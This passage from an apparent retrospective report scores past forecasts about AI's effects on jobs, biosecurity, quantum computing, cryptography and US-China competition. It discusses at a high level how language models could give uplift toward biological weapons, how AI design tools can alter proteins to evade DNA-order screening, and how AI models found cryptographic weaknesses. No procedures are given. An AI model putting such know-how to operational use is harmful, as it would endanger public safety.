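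Unemployment figures also leave out people who have stopped looking for work, and Furman worried more about people dropping out of the workforce this way than about mass unemployment. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work had fallen from 98 per cent in the 1950s to 88 per cent by 2016, and he feared that new technology would push it lower.

Firms' expectations about AI and employment differ. Genre and Parpais report a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms, conducted between late February and early April 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. In a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) published in May, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth, though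 this may only be because growing firms buy more AI.

### Tasks or whole jobs?

The White House did not choose between its two estimates, but it reported the OECD researchers' conclusion that many occupations would change and relatively few would disappear. Stanford's panel had similarly expected, in September 2016, that AI would replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term. So far this has proved right. People use language models for particular tasks, and the occupations that use them most still employ more people than in 2022.

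But people can still lose jobs when tasks are automated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge people learn in formal education and complements what they learn from experience. Junior employees often do work that follows set steps and is easy to check, so a firm can give that work to a model, keep its senior staff and stop recruiting. An Irish government report also found that the adjustment came mainly through hiring and entry, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*.

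Neither of the estimates behind the White House report could have shown whether AI would affect new programmers differently from experienced ones. Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a single score, so a trainee programmer and one with twenty years' experience had the same risk. The OECD figures separated workers by education and put 44 per cent of Americans without a high school diploma in highly automatable jobs, against 1 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree. On those figures, a new graduate looking for a first job in software was among the workers least at risk of automation.

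## Did they see AI and biology coming together?

The White House economists expected scarce skills to protect well-paid jobs. Arms-control researchers similarly assumed that making a biological weapon takes more expertise than most terrorists have. Language models have weakened both assumptions. The one about weapons has held up better, because a model can explain a laboratory procedure but the person asking still has to carry it out.

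Four texts from the period discuss biology or the misuse of AI in enough detail to judge. Three of them correctly predicted that AI would speed up biology, but they were much less accurate about how it would do so.

### How much attention did AI get?

AI is a minor subject in the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018). The US Department of Defense had asked for a study of synthetic biology, which uses engineering methods to design or alter organisms. The committee sorted twelve things an attacker might do with it into five levels of concern, based on how easy the technology was to use, how well the result would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how far the country could limit the damage.

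The committee gave its highest rankings to re-creating known viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and using microbes to produce harmful substances inside the body. It ranked inventing a new pathogen (an organism that causes disease) near the bottom, because nobody knew enough about what such an organism needs to survive. The committee called the ranking a snapshot. Its members had seen no classified information, and they did not consider whether an attacker could steal a germ more easily than build one.

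The National Academies committee also named the bottlenecks that held most of these attacks back. Some were practical, such as turning a long stretch of manufactured DNA into a living organism. Others were gaps in knowledge, above all about how a change in genes alters what an organism does. The committee mentioned machine learning as one aid to computer modelling, noting that it could draw on past experiments, including failed ones. It thought the resulting rules "should greatly improve" later designs.

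In *Bio Plus X*, a March 2019 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin examined what happens when biology combines with AI, robotics and 3D printing. They drew on interviews and a session at a security conference in September 2018. They warned against exaggerating the danger, since turning these technologies into weapons still took expertise that most people lacked.

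Brundage and colleagues sorted threats into digital, physical and political, and left out biology. Their Oxford workshop had brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. They argued that AI could do work that normally takes human labour, intelligence and expertise, which would make attacks cheaper and let more people carry them out. This argument fits biology well and is close to the present worry that chatbots could help people make biological weapons, but they applied it to hacking, drones and propaganda.

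Biology had become prominent by March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* listed AI-enabled biotechnology as one of five threats to the United States. The commissioners wrote that AI "may enable" someone to engineer a pathogen to be more lethal or to target people with a particular genetic profile.

### Genetic data and state programmes

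Brockmann and colleagues reasoned from what machine learning was good at in 2019, which was finding statistical patterns when given a great deal of data. Biology had such data in DNA sequences and patient records, so a model could learn which genes are associated with which diseases and estimate, for example, a person's risk of breast cancer.

An attacker could misuse the same knowledge to design a weapon that spreads widely but harms only people with certain genes. The National Academies committee had written that specialists had feared such a weapon for decades but thought it implausible, and that it might become more feasible as health data spread and AI improved. Brockmann and colleagues did not consider it urgent, because they thought only a rich and determined attacker would try it and anyone wanting to kill a particular person would find a gun or poison easier. They also worried that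 AI might help an attacker make an existing pathogen more dangerous, and that hackers might steal genetic data.

The American commissioners focused on the government of China, which had what they called an "all-of-nation" approach to AI and a genetics company, BGI Group, with huge collections of DNA data. They wanted officials to warn the public about BGI's links to the Chinese government, and they wanted the US biodefence strategy to cover human enhancement and the abuse of genetic data.

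A weapon that targets a genetic group is still hypothetical. In August 2024 the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) counted it among capabilities that "remain speculative". Brockmann and colleagues' view that it was not urgent has been correct so far. The commissioners' phrase "may enable" is too vague to judge as right or wrong.

Their forecast that China would be a "formidable competitor" in biology has proved correct. China produces over three times as much high-impact synthetic biology research as the United States and exports roughly 40 per cent of the world's active pharmaceutical ingredients, according to CNAS (2025). A second American commission, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, warned in 2025 that China might soon overtake the United States, partly because of its AI-driven drug discovery. These findings don't show how much China's DNA collections contributed,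 but American politicians still treat the collections as a danger. The biotechnology commission recommended blocking China's access to sensitive American biological data, and a bill introduced in 2025 would ban the disclosure of certain genetic information to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*.

### Proteins

The first big advance came from a different kind of data. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Biologists could read a chain's sequence cheaply, but working out its shape could take months or years in the laboratory.

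In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. For most of the proteins, its predictions were about as accurate as the laboratory measurements. It had learned from a public database of shapes that scientists had worked out over decades. Scientists have since used AlphaFold to predict hundreds of millions of structures, according to Bio.News' *NCSEB report urges support in U.S. biotech competitiveness*. Demis Hassabis, whom the Lords had met at DeepMind in 2017, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his colleague John Jumper for this work. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins by computer.

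All four groups had clues that AI and biology were coming together. In 2018 the National Academies committee cited Baker's laboratory as an example of increasingly accurate modelling of protein folding. Brundage and colleagues thought AI was likely to succeed at a task if progress was quick to measure or if people had produced plenty of examples of success, and protein folding had both a regular contest and a large public database. An earlier version of AlphaFold came first in the contest of December 2018, three months before *Bio Plus X* appeared. The American commissioners published three months after AlphaFold 2's success, yet they did not mention proteins in their passage on AI-enabled biotechnology.

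The authors were partly right about the mechanism. A specialised tool did learn from a large collection of biological data, but the data described the shapes of proteins, not the genes of patients, and the tool came from a company, not a state programme. Brockmann and colleagues deserve some credit on the last point, because they had observed that civilian firms were leading AI.

The National Academies committee made its best prediction about defence. It warned that defences based on lists of known pathogens would not be enough once people could design new variants. Companies that make DNA to order check requests against lists of known dangerous sequences. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), researchers showed late in 2025 that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins so that they kept their function but most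 commercial screening would miss them. This bore out the committee's warning, though the committee had treated AI as a side issue.

### Chatbots that know laboratory work

The second advance came through general chatbots, which none of the four groups had in mind. The first large language models learned biology from the textbooks and research papers in their training text, though nobody trained them specifically for it, so a beginner could ask them for help. In 2018, someone looking for an AI tool for biology would have needed to know which specialised program to use and how to prepare data for it.

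By 2026 the best models outscored specialists on tests of biological knowledge. In April, SecureBio (2026), which tests AI models for biological risk, examined an unreleased model that beat all the expert human scores on such tests. The model's results were also strong, but less conclusive, on longer tasks that involve doing biological work on a computer. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, the model set new records on three of four knowledge tests. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hazardous questions, so these results don't show what an ordinary customer could get from the model.

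The developers have responded with stronger safeguards. Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a weapon, though it had not established that it would. In July 2026 OpenAI treated all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as "High" in biological and chemical risk, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The three include Luna, the cheapest, so the concern now extends beyond a company's most expensive model.

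Anthropic went further in November 2026 and released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biological safeguards, while biomedical research organisations can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had listed a similar idea, licensed access through a central provider, among those worth studying. Such controls work only while the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters.

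Measuring how much a chatbot helps a beginner is harder than testing its knowledge. Researchers have studied this with uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with people who do not. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded American body, reports that people with modest scientific training wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they could use a leading model. A better plan helps an attacker, but these trials graded only the plans, and growing and handling a pathogen takes practical skill that a written plan does not provide.

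In 2019, Brockmann and colleagues wrote that an attacker would need a laboratory and a level of expertise that most terrorist groups lacked or would struggle to find. Their claim about expertise has partly held up, since models supply much of the knowledge but little of the practical skill. A forecaster who assumed no change would have been about as accurate and, like Brockmann and colleagues, would not have foreseen chatbots.

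### Chatbots that use biological design tools

Biosecurity specialists usually discuss language models and biological design tools separately. The National Academies now advise people judging a risk to ask whether the user is an amateur or an expert, and which kind of tool they are using. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) has one part on biological AI systems and another on general-purpose models. The distinction is useful because a design tool mainly helps people who already know what to ask of it, while a chatbot can help a beginner.

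AI and biology are now merging. OpenAI has built GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology that can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. It completed 75.1 per cent of the tasks in BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, could also run protein-design software.

A model that designs proteins can be useful even if most of its designs fail. If each design independently had a one in ten chance of working, a laboratory that tested 29 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked, since 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95. In practice some proteins are harder to design than others, so the number needed would vary. The National Academies committee had described a field in which it was often "cheaper to make than to think". Its example was a team that made and tested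 more than 7,000 genes because that was easier than predicting what they would do. A model that proposes a few dozen good candidates would make the thinking easier as well.

The committee thought biological design would continue to rely at least partly on trial and error for the foreseeable future. It expected better tools to reduce the number of designs to test, but did not expect computers to replace laboratory testing. For whole organisms, this has held true so far.

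AI has done less to ease the committee's harder bottleneck, predicting how genes shape the behaviour of a whole organism. Designing a pathogen is a far bigger problem than designing a single protein. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) says future models might predict properties such as how severe a disease a pathogen causes, but only with larger and more reliable datasets than researchers had. Brockmann and colleagues had said much the same about machine learning's dependence on data.

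### Did anyone get the timing right?

In 2018 the National Academies committee wrote that it was "impossible to predict precisely when" the bottlenecks would ease, and that the advances might come from technologies outside synthetic biology. This was not a forecast of timing that can be scored, but it was sound advice for a department deciding what to watch. About two and a half years later, an AI company produced AlphaFold 2.

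Brundage and colleagues left chatbots and pathogens out of their five-year survey, which was a smaller mistake than it looks today. AlphaFold 2 and ChatGPT both appeared within those five years, but the first stronger biological safeguards came more than two years after the period ended. The National Academies still described the combination of AI and biology as "relatively new" in 2025.

The NSCAI made the boldest claim about timing, writing that adversaries had already built and used each of its five threats against the United States, or soon would. One of the five was AI-enabled biotechnology. If that meant Chinese competition, the prediction came true quickly. If it meant an attack with an engineered germ, American specialists still discuss it as something to prepare for, as in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. The commission put both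 under the same heading, so its "soon" is too vague to score.

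## Did quantum computing speed up AI, as some expected?

Some advisers expected AI to benefit from quantum computing. By December 2026 it had not, and developers had trained every leading AI model on conventional chips.

### What is a quantum computer good at?

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n linked qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, or about a trillion for 40 qubits, and a single operation can change all of them. But measuring the 40 qubits destroys the combination and gives only 40 ordinary bits. A useful quantum algorithm therefore has to make the wrong answers cancel each other out before the measurement, and computer scientists know how to do this for only some kinds of problem.

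Factoring is the best-known example. RSA, a cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to get a given product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could find them quickly. In RSA-2048, a common version, the product is 2,048 bits long.

Machine learning also looked like a candidate for quantum speedup, because training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a few dozen qubits can represent a very large table. From 2009, researchers published quantum algorithms for related arithmetic that were, in theory, exponentially faster than any known method for an ordinary computer.

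### Who expected help for AI?

The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that wrote the AI report of October 2016, also published two reports on national strategy for quantum research, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a Washington think tank. In September 2018 the House of Representatives passed the National Quantum Initiative Act, which set aside $1.275 billion for research over five years, GeekWire reported. The president signed a version of it that December.

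In March 2021 the NSCAI proposed a shared pool of computing for AI researchers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Commission Urges US to Focus on National Security Quantum Apps* (2021), the commissioners wanted it to help develop algorithms that split the work between an ordinary computer and a small, error-prone quantum chip. They also wanted the government to announce what it would use quantum computers for, so that companies would see a market and invest. This advice assumed that small, error-prone chips would soon be useful.

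After the period ended, the House Science Committee (2023) made a much stronger claim, writing in a briefing paper for a June 2023 hearing that a quantum computer would have a "significant (orders of magnitude) speed advantage" in every area of data analytics. Celia Merzbacher, head of the industry group QED-C, later told the committee only that quantum computers "may improve AI model training", which is too vague to score.

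The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) is the main cautious text. It said quantum computers were unlikely to replace ordinary ones and would work beside them as special-purpose devices. It also listed most of the obstacles that have kept quantum computers out of AI.

### Why was there no speed-up?

Loading data into a quantum computer is a serious problem. Forty qubits can represent a trillion numbers, but nobody has a practical way to load a trillion existing numbers into them quickly. The committee wrote that for problems with large inputs, loading would typically take longer than the calculation and remove much of the advantage. Training a language model is an extreme case. Simulating a molecule needs far less input, which helps explain why NERSC, a supercomputing centre of the US Department of Energy, expects exponential speed-ups on some scientific problems.

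Getting the results out is also hard. Training has to output the model's parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. A 40-qubit machine yields 40 bits per run, so reading out even one bit per parameter would take more than four billion runs.

Quantum computers also make many mistakes. An ordinary chip can correct a slightly wrong signal by rounding it to 0 or 1, but a qubit's state can't be rounded this way because every mixture of 0 and 1 is valid. In mid-2018, operations on two qubits went wrong more than a few per cent of the time in machines with at least five qubits. At an error rate of 3 per cent, a program with a hundred such operations would finish without a mistake about one time in twenty. Engineers can combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit, but this makes the machine much larger and slower.

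Some of the promised advantages also disappeared when researchers found better algorithms for ordinary computers. In 2016 two computer scientists published a quantum algorithm for recommending products from a huge table of customers' preferences, and it seemed exponentially faster than anything an ordinary computer could do. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then a student at the University of Texas, found an algorithm for ordinary computers that removed the exponential gap. Tang had noticed that the quantum algorithm assumed the data was stored in a convenient way, and made the same assumption for the ordinary computer. Researchers soon used this idea to remove the exponential advantage of several other quantum algorithms for machine learning.

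According to *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025), specialists now widely accept that even a fully error-corrected quantum computer will not suit every task. They expect it to be an accelerator attached to ordinary supercomputers, much as the National Academies committee did. The House committee's claim about every area of data analytics is therefore wrong, and the reasons had been published four years earlier.

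The commissioners' advice rested on a more modest premise, but it was also wrong as guidance for the early 2020s, because small, error-prone quantum chips have not helped to train any leading model. The general hope that quantum computers will one day speed up AI has no date and can't yet be judged right or wrong. In July 2026, a US government goal was still to have an error-corrected machine large enough for major scientific advances by 2028, according to SCAC (2026), a committee that advises the Department of Energy. Meanwhile, AI has advanced through better algorithms and far more computing power from conventional chips.

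### When will a quantum computer break RSA?

In its one forecast with a deadline, the National Academies committee said it would be "highly unexpected" for anyone to build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within the next decade, or by about 2029. Breaking even the weaker 1,024-bit version would take a machine more than 100,000 times larger than those of 2018, with error rates about 100 times lower. The committee declined to say when such a machine might exist and instead suggested ways to measure progress, starting with the number of physical qubits at a given error rate.

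In 2019 Google researchers estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million error-prone qubits. By 2025 better methods had cut their estimate to a million qubits running for about a week, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*.

Quantum computers have improved too, but they are still far short of the requirement. Google's Willow chip of December 2024 passed one of the committee's milestones, a logical qubit with clearly fewer errors than the physical ones inside it. Willow has 105 qubits. Reaching a million by the end of 2029 would mean multiplying that number by about six every year for five years without raising the error rate. This would be easier if the requirement fell further.

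Opinions on the timing still differ widely. Merzbacher told Congress that about half of 82 companies in a QED-C survey expected a "utility-scale" quantum computer within two to five years. But such a machine could be commercially useful without being able to break RSA, and companies in the field have an incentive to be optimistic. Two researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, expected RSA-2048 to stay safe for at least a few decades, barring unexpected advances, according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computing is a Long-Term Cybersecurity Risk, But Deserves Immediate Attention*.

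The forecast cannot be judged yet, but it will probably prove right. If "highly unexpected" means a 5 per cent chance, the squared error will be 0.0025 if no such machine exists by the deadline and about 0.90 if one does. A forecaster who assumed no change would have made much the same prediction, so the committee deserves more credit for explaining how large the gap was and how to measure it.

### What has AI done for quantum computing and cryptography?

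AI has helped quantum computing, rather than the other way round. QED-C's *Quantum Computing and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, which came out of an October 2024 workshop in Seattle, describes AI as a technology that already produces value and quantum computing as still in its early days. According to R&D World's summary, it argues that ordinary machine learning can speed up quantum research, while quantum machines may "eventually" run demanding AI work.

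Error correction is one use of AI in quantum computing. Measuring a qubit that holds data would destroy its state, so engineers place check qubits next to it and measure those repeatedly. These measurements show only that an error has occurred nearby, so a program called a decoder has to infer the most probable error from their pattern. Neural networks are good at this kind of pattern recognition, and in 2024 Google DeepMind trained a transformer called AlphaQubit as a decoder.

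AI has had a bigger effect on cryptography. Cryptographers have spent years designing "post-quantum" ciphers, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. In July 2026 Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The model also found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected a system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

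On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that an unreleased Claude model had found. It concerns lattice cryptography, the basis of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST's) main post-quantum standards. Lattice schemes hide a secret in a large set of linear equations and add a small random error to each one. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough to recover the secret. To save space and time, NIST's standards use structured lattices, whose equations follow a regular pattern in which a short row of numbers generates a whole block of coefficients. The new algorithm exploits this pattern.

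The result is that, for a fixed number of blocks, the computation needed for an attack grows roughly as n to the power of log n, where n is the size of each block. This is far slower than exponential growth. For example, when n doubles from 256 to 512, 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², while n^(log₂ n) rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

These figures illustrate the growth but leave out the enormous constants in the real formula. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the visible universe, would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding blocks, so the attack's advantage at very large n does not apply to them directly.

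The review group, a panel of cryptographers, expects others to improve the attack soon but does not know whether this will make the standards easier to break. It advised continuing the move to post-quantum ciphers, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far fewer operations. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

The experts differed on what users should do. The review group told users to choose the highest security level their systems can support, and to combine ciphers that rest on different mathematics. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits saw no need for those already using the standards to act immediately. Ryan (2026) explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that a rushed change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the new attack.

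### The other announcement

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum ciphers. The agency was referring to a different discovery from the lattice algorithm. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers.

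| | Lattice algorithm | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | 30 November 2026 | 2 December (NSA) and 5 December (the companies) |
| Cryptography concerned | Structured lattices, the basis of newer ciphers | Some ciphers now in use; the companies named none |
| Effect on NIST's post-quantum standards | Impractical against them so far | None |
| Method | Published in full | Withheld |

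The NSA and two other US agencies wrote that the weaknesses "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common type of cipher, was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). His advice was a precaution and does not establish which ciphers are weak. The NSA described the discovery as a threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing".

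### Was it right to advise an early move?

The National Academies committee thought a code-breaking quantum computer was probably more than a decade away, but it wanted governments and companies to start moving to post-quantum ciphers as soon as possible. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. The committee also expected the change of ciphers to take more than a decade, because it takes that long to retire a web standard. If a message has to stay secret for ten years and changing the ciphers takes twelve, the work has to start 22 years before the machine arrives.

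This part of the reasoning has held up well. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017) lists the agency's first standardisation conference in April 2018. NIST published its first finished standards in August 2024, within the 2020s, as the committee had predicted. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the agency set out the rest of the timetable in October 2026: federal systems should use post-quantum methods for agreeing on secret keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, and NIST will disallow the vulnerable older methods after 2035, 17 years after the first conference.

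The advice has held up. The change to post-quantum methods is further along for secret keys than for signatures, because stored messages are the more urgent problem. Ryan reports that NIST's new method for secret keys already works in most web browsers, including Chrome and Safari, and in the messaging services Signal and iMessage. The committee deserves little credit for starting the process, because NIST had held its first conference months before the committee reported.

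The committee's two findings on cryptography consider only the danger from a large quantum computer. The urgency of December 2026 came from AI models, which run on ordinary chips. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to new ciphers several years from now, but have brought this forward to the first half of 2027. The new ciphers rest on different mathematics from the ones in which AI models found undisclosed weaknesses, so an organisation that switched early for fear of quantum computers is protected against those weaknesses too.

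## Did they judge where AI power would concentrate?

Very few organisations, nearly all of them American or Chinese, could have trained the models that Anthropic and OpenAI used to find weaknesses in the internet's ciphers. Of the conferences and commissions of 2015 to 2020, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) thought hardest about who would end up with this kind of power, and its commissioners worried more about countries than companies.

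### The American warning and the Chinese plan

The commissioners described China as a stronger rival in March 2021 than they had in November 2019. In 2019 they were concerned that America's role as the leading innovator "is threatened", Federal News Network reported. They thought China was ahead on some aspects of AI but not overall, and the vice chairman, Robert Work, said they had "tried not to have a scorecard", according to FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'*. In March 2021 the *Final Report Executive Summary* said China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" and a leader in some applications.

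The warning is too vague to score as a forecast. The claim was that China was able to catch up within the decade if nothing changed, and even a large American lead when the decade ends in March 2031 would not contradict it. The description of China in 2021 and the commissioners' reasons for worrying are easier to check.

Their ten-year horizon was close to the Chinese government's. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set targets for three dates. The figures below come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

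| Year | Intended standing | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Ding (2018) calculated in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that China's 2020 target for its core AI industry required tenfold growth in three years, or more than doubling every year. The later targets require growth of only about 20 per cent a year. Ding also noted that the line between the core industry and related ones is fuzzy. Officials could therefore meet the money targets by moving that line, so the targets are too vague to score.

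China has met its 2025 target of leading the world in "some technologies". Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, and China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But the target was easy. The State Council had claimed in the same plan that China already led the world in speech and image recognition, so a forecaster who assumed no change would have made the same prediction. It is too early to judge the 2030 target.

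Two details of the plan look better now than in 2017. Its long list of research topics includes computing models "with natural language understanding at the core", which is closer to a large language model than anything in the Stanford report's forecasts for 2030. The State Council also made openness one of the plan's four basic principles, including the sharing of open-source software, long before Chinese laboratories became known for giving their models away.

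### Would China's data decide the contest?

In 2018 and 2019 many people expected China to win the competition in AI because it had more data. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, gave the best-known version of this argument in *AI Superpowers* (2018). Lee argued that researchers had already made and published the main breakthroughs, so every country had the same algorithms. Applying them required many competent engineers more than a few geniuses, and China had the engineers. The quality of a product would then depend on how much data it learned from. Chinese companies delivered meals and rented out bicycles as well as running apps, so they collected far more data about their customers' lives than American companies did. If data was the new oil, Lee wrote, then "China is the new Saudi Arabia". *Messier than Oil*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology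 (CSET) at Georgetown University, quotes this line.

The Chinese government made the same claim in its plan, which lists "massive data resources" and a huge market among China's unique advantages. Jennifer Zhu Scott, an AI investor based in Hong Kong, also told Fortune (2019) that China's strength was its data and its market, while America's was its ability to attract talent from around the world.

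Each step of Lee's argument was reasonable for narrow AI. A program that recommends restaurants gets better with more records of what people ordered. But the argument held only if data mattered much more than anything else, and if the data that mattered was the kind companies collect from their users.

Ding tested the first assumption by measuring each country's share of the world total in four drivers of AI (hardware, data, research and commercial activity) and combining the shares into an index. China scored 17 and the United States 33, with China ahead only in data. Ding found that data would need more than four times the weight of each of the other drivers for the two scores to be equal. He called the index a first rough estimate, since he had to use whatever statistics existed for both countries. Still, the result showed how heavily believers in the data advantage had to weight data.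 "I think some of the rhetoric about China's AI advances has been overblown", Ding told Axios (*Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says*, 2018).

The second assumption got a close look in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), an analysis from a think tank in Chicago. It divides data into five dimensions:

- quantity, where China's enormous home market let companies grow fast, but WeChat had stopped at 1.1 billion users while Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world
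- depth, or how many parts of a person's life the data covers, where China was ahead
- quality, where America was ahead because its records were more accurate and more of them were already in digital form
- diversity, where America was ahead because its companies had users in so many countries
- access to data from public places, such as street cameras, where China was ahead

The analysis ends with a conditional forecast that has held up very well. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. If similar methods proved widely useful, user data would become less valuable, while advanced chips and research talent would become more valuable.

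Jason Matheny, the director of CSET and one of the NSCAI's own commissioners, was sceptical too. He said that data was not "a general-purpose resource", according to CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*. Records of what people buy in Shanghai, for example, do not help to train a program that reads medical scans.

The prediction that China's data would make it the leader in AI was wrong, as the doubters had argued. Large language models learned mostly from internet text, which a laboratory in San Francisco could collect as easily as one in Beijing, and they did not need the payment histories of a billion customers. Reinforcement learning later became central to reasoning models, much as MacroPolo's analysis had allowed for. Lee's argument may still hold for products that depend on local records, such as face recognition for the Chinese police, but those products have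 not decided who leads in AI.

### How far behind is China now?

The most quoted comparison comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers to their request. In Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the best American model scores 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, puts the American lead in March 2026 at "just 2.7%", under a heading about the lead evaporating. Fudan University identifies the two models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

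That percentage means less than it seems to. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If one model's rating is d points above the other's, the chance that a voter prefers its answer is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 39-point gap means people preferred the American model about 56 per cent of the time, a small lead. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that chance unchanged but cut the "2.7 per cent" lead to 1.6, so the 56 per cent is the useful figure. The Next Web compares the 2.7 per cent with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those are differences in test scores, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

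Epoch AI measures how many months each Chinese model came out after an American model had reached the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months, ranging from four to fourteen, and every model at the frontier has been American. For general-purpose models, this is the best evidence against calling China a peer in 2021. The commissioners' description was still partly right, since they wrote "in many areas", and a seven-month lag in such a fast-moving field puts Chinese laboratories ahead of all others except a few American ones.

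The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office within NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The office concluded that the gap between US and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder suspects the office of having a political agenda and reports in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that independent measurements show the gap holding roughly steady.

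On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. These counts are weaker evidence than the outside ranking because companies choose which benchmarks to publish.

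### Why sound measures disagree

Arena and Epoch AI disagree partly because they test models on different work. Most people who vote on Arena ask for ordinary things, such as a letter or an explanation, and a model half a year behind can often write a letter just as good. Epoch's index includes hard benchmarks where the best models still fail. So it can be true that most users would hardly notice the difference between the best American and Chinese models, but a mathematician or a software company would.

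A lag in months also depends on how fast the best models are improving. It is roughly the gap in points divided by the number of points the best score gains per month. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average since January 2026. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. Epoch measured a lag of only four months, which suggests that the best models were improving faster than their long-run pace. When progress speeds up, a model can be fewer months behind even if it is just as many points behind. The date of the comparison also matters, because every important release changes the ranking.

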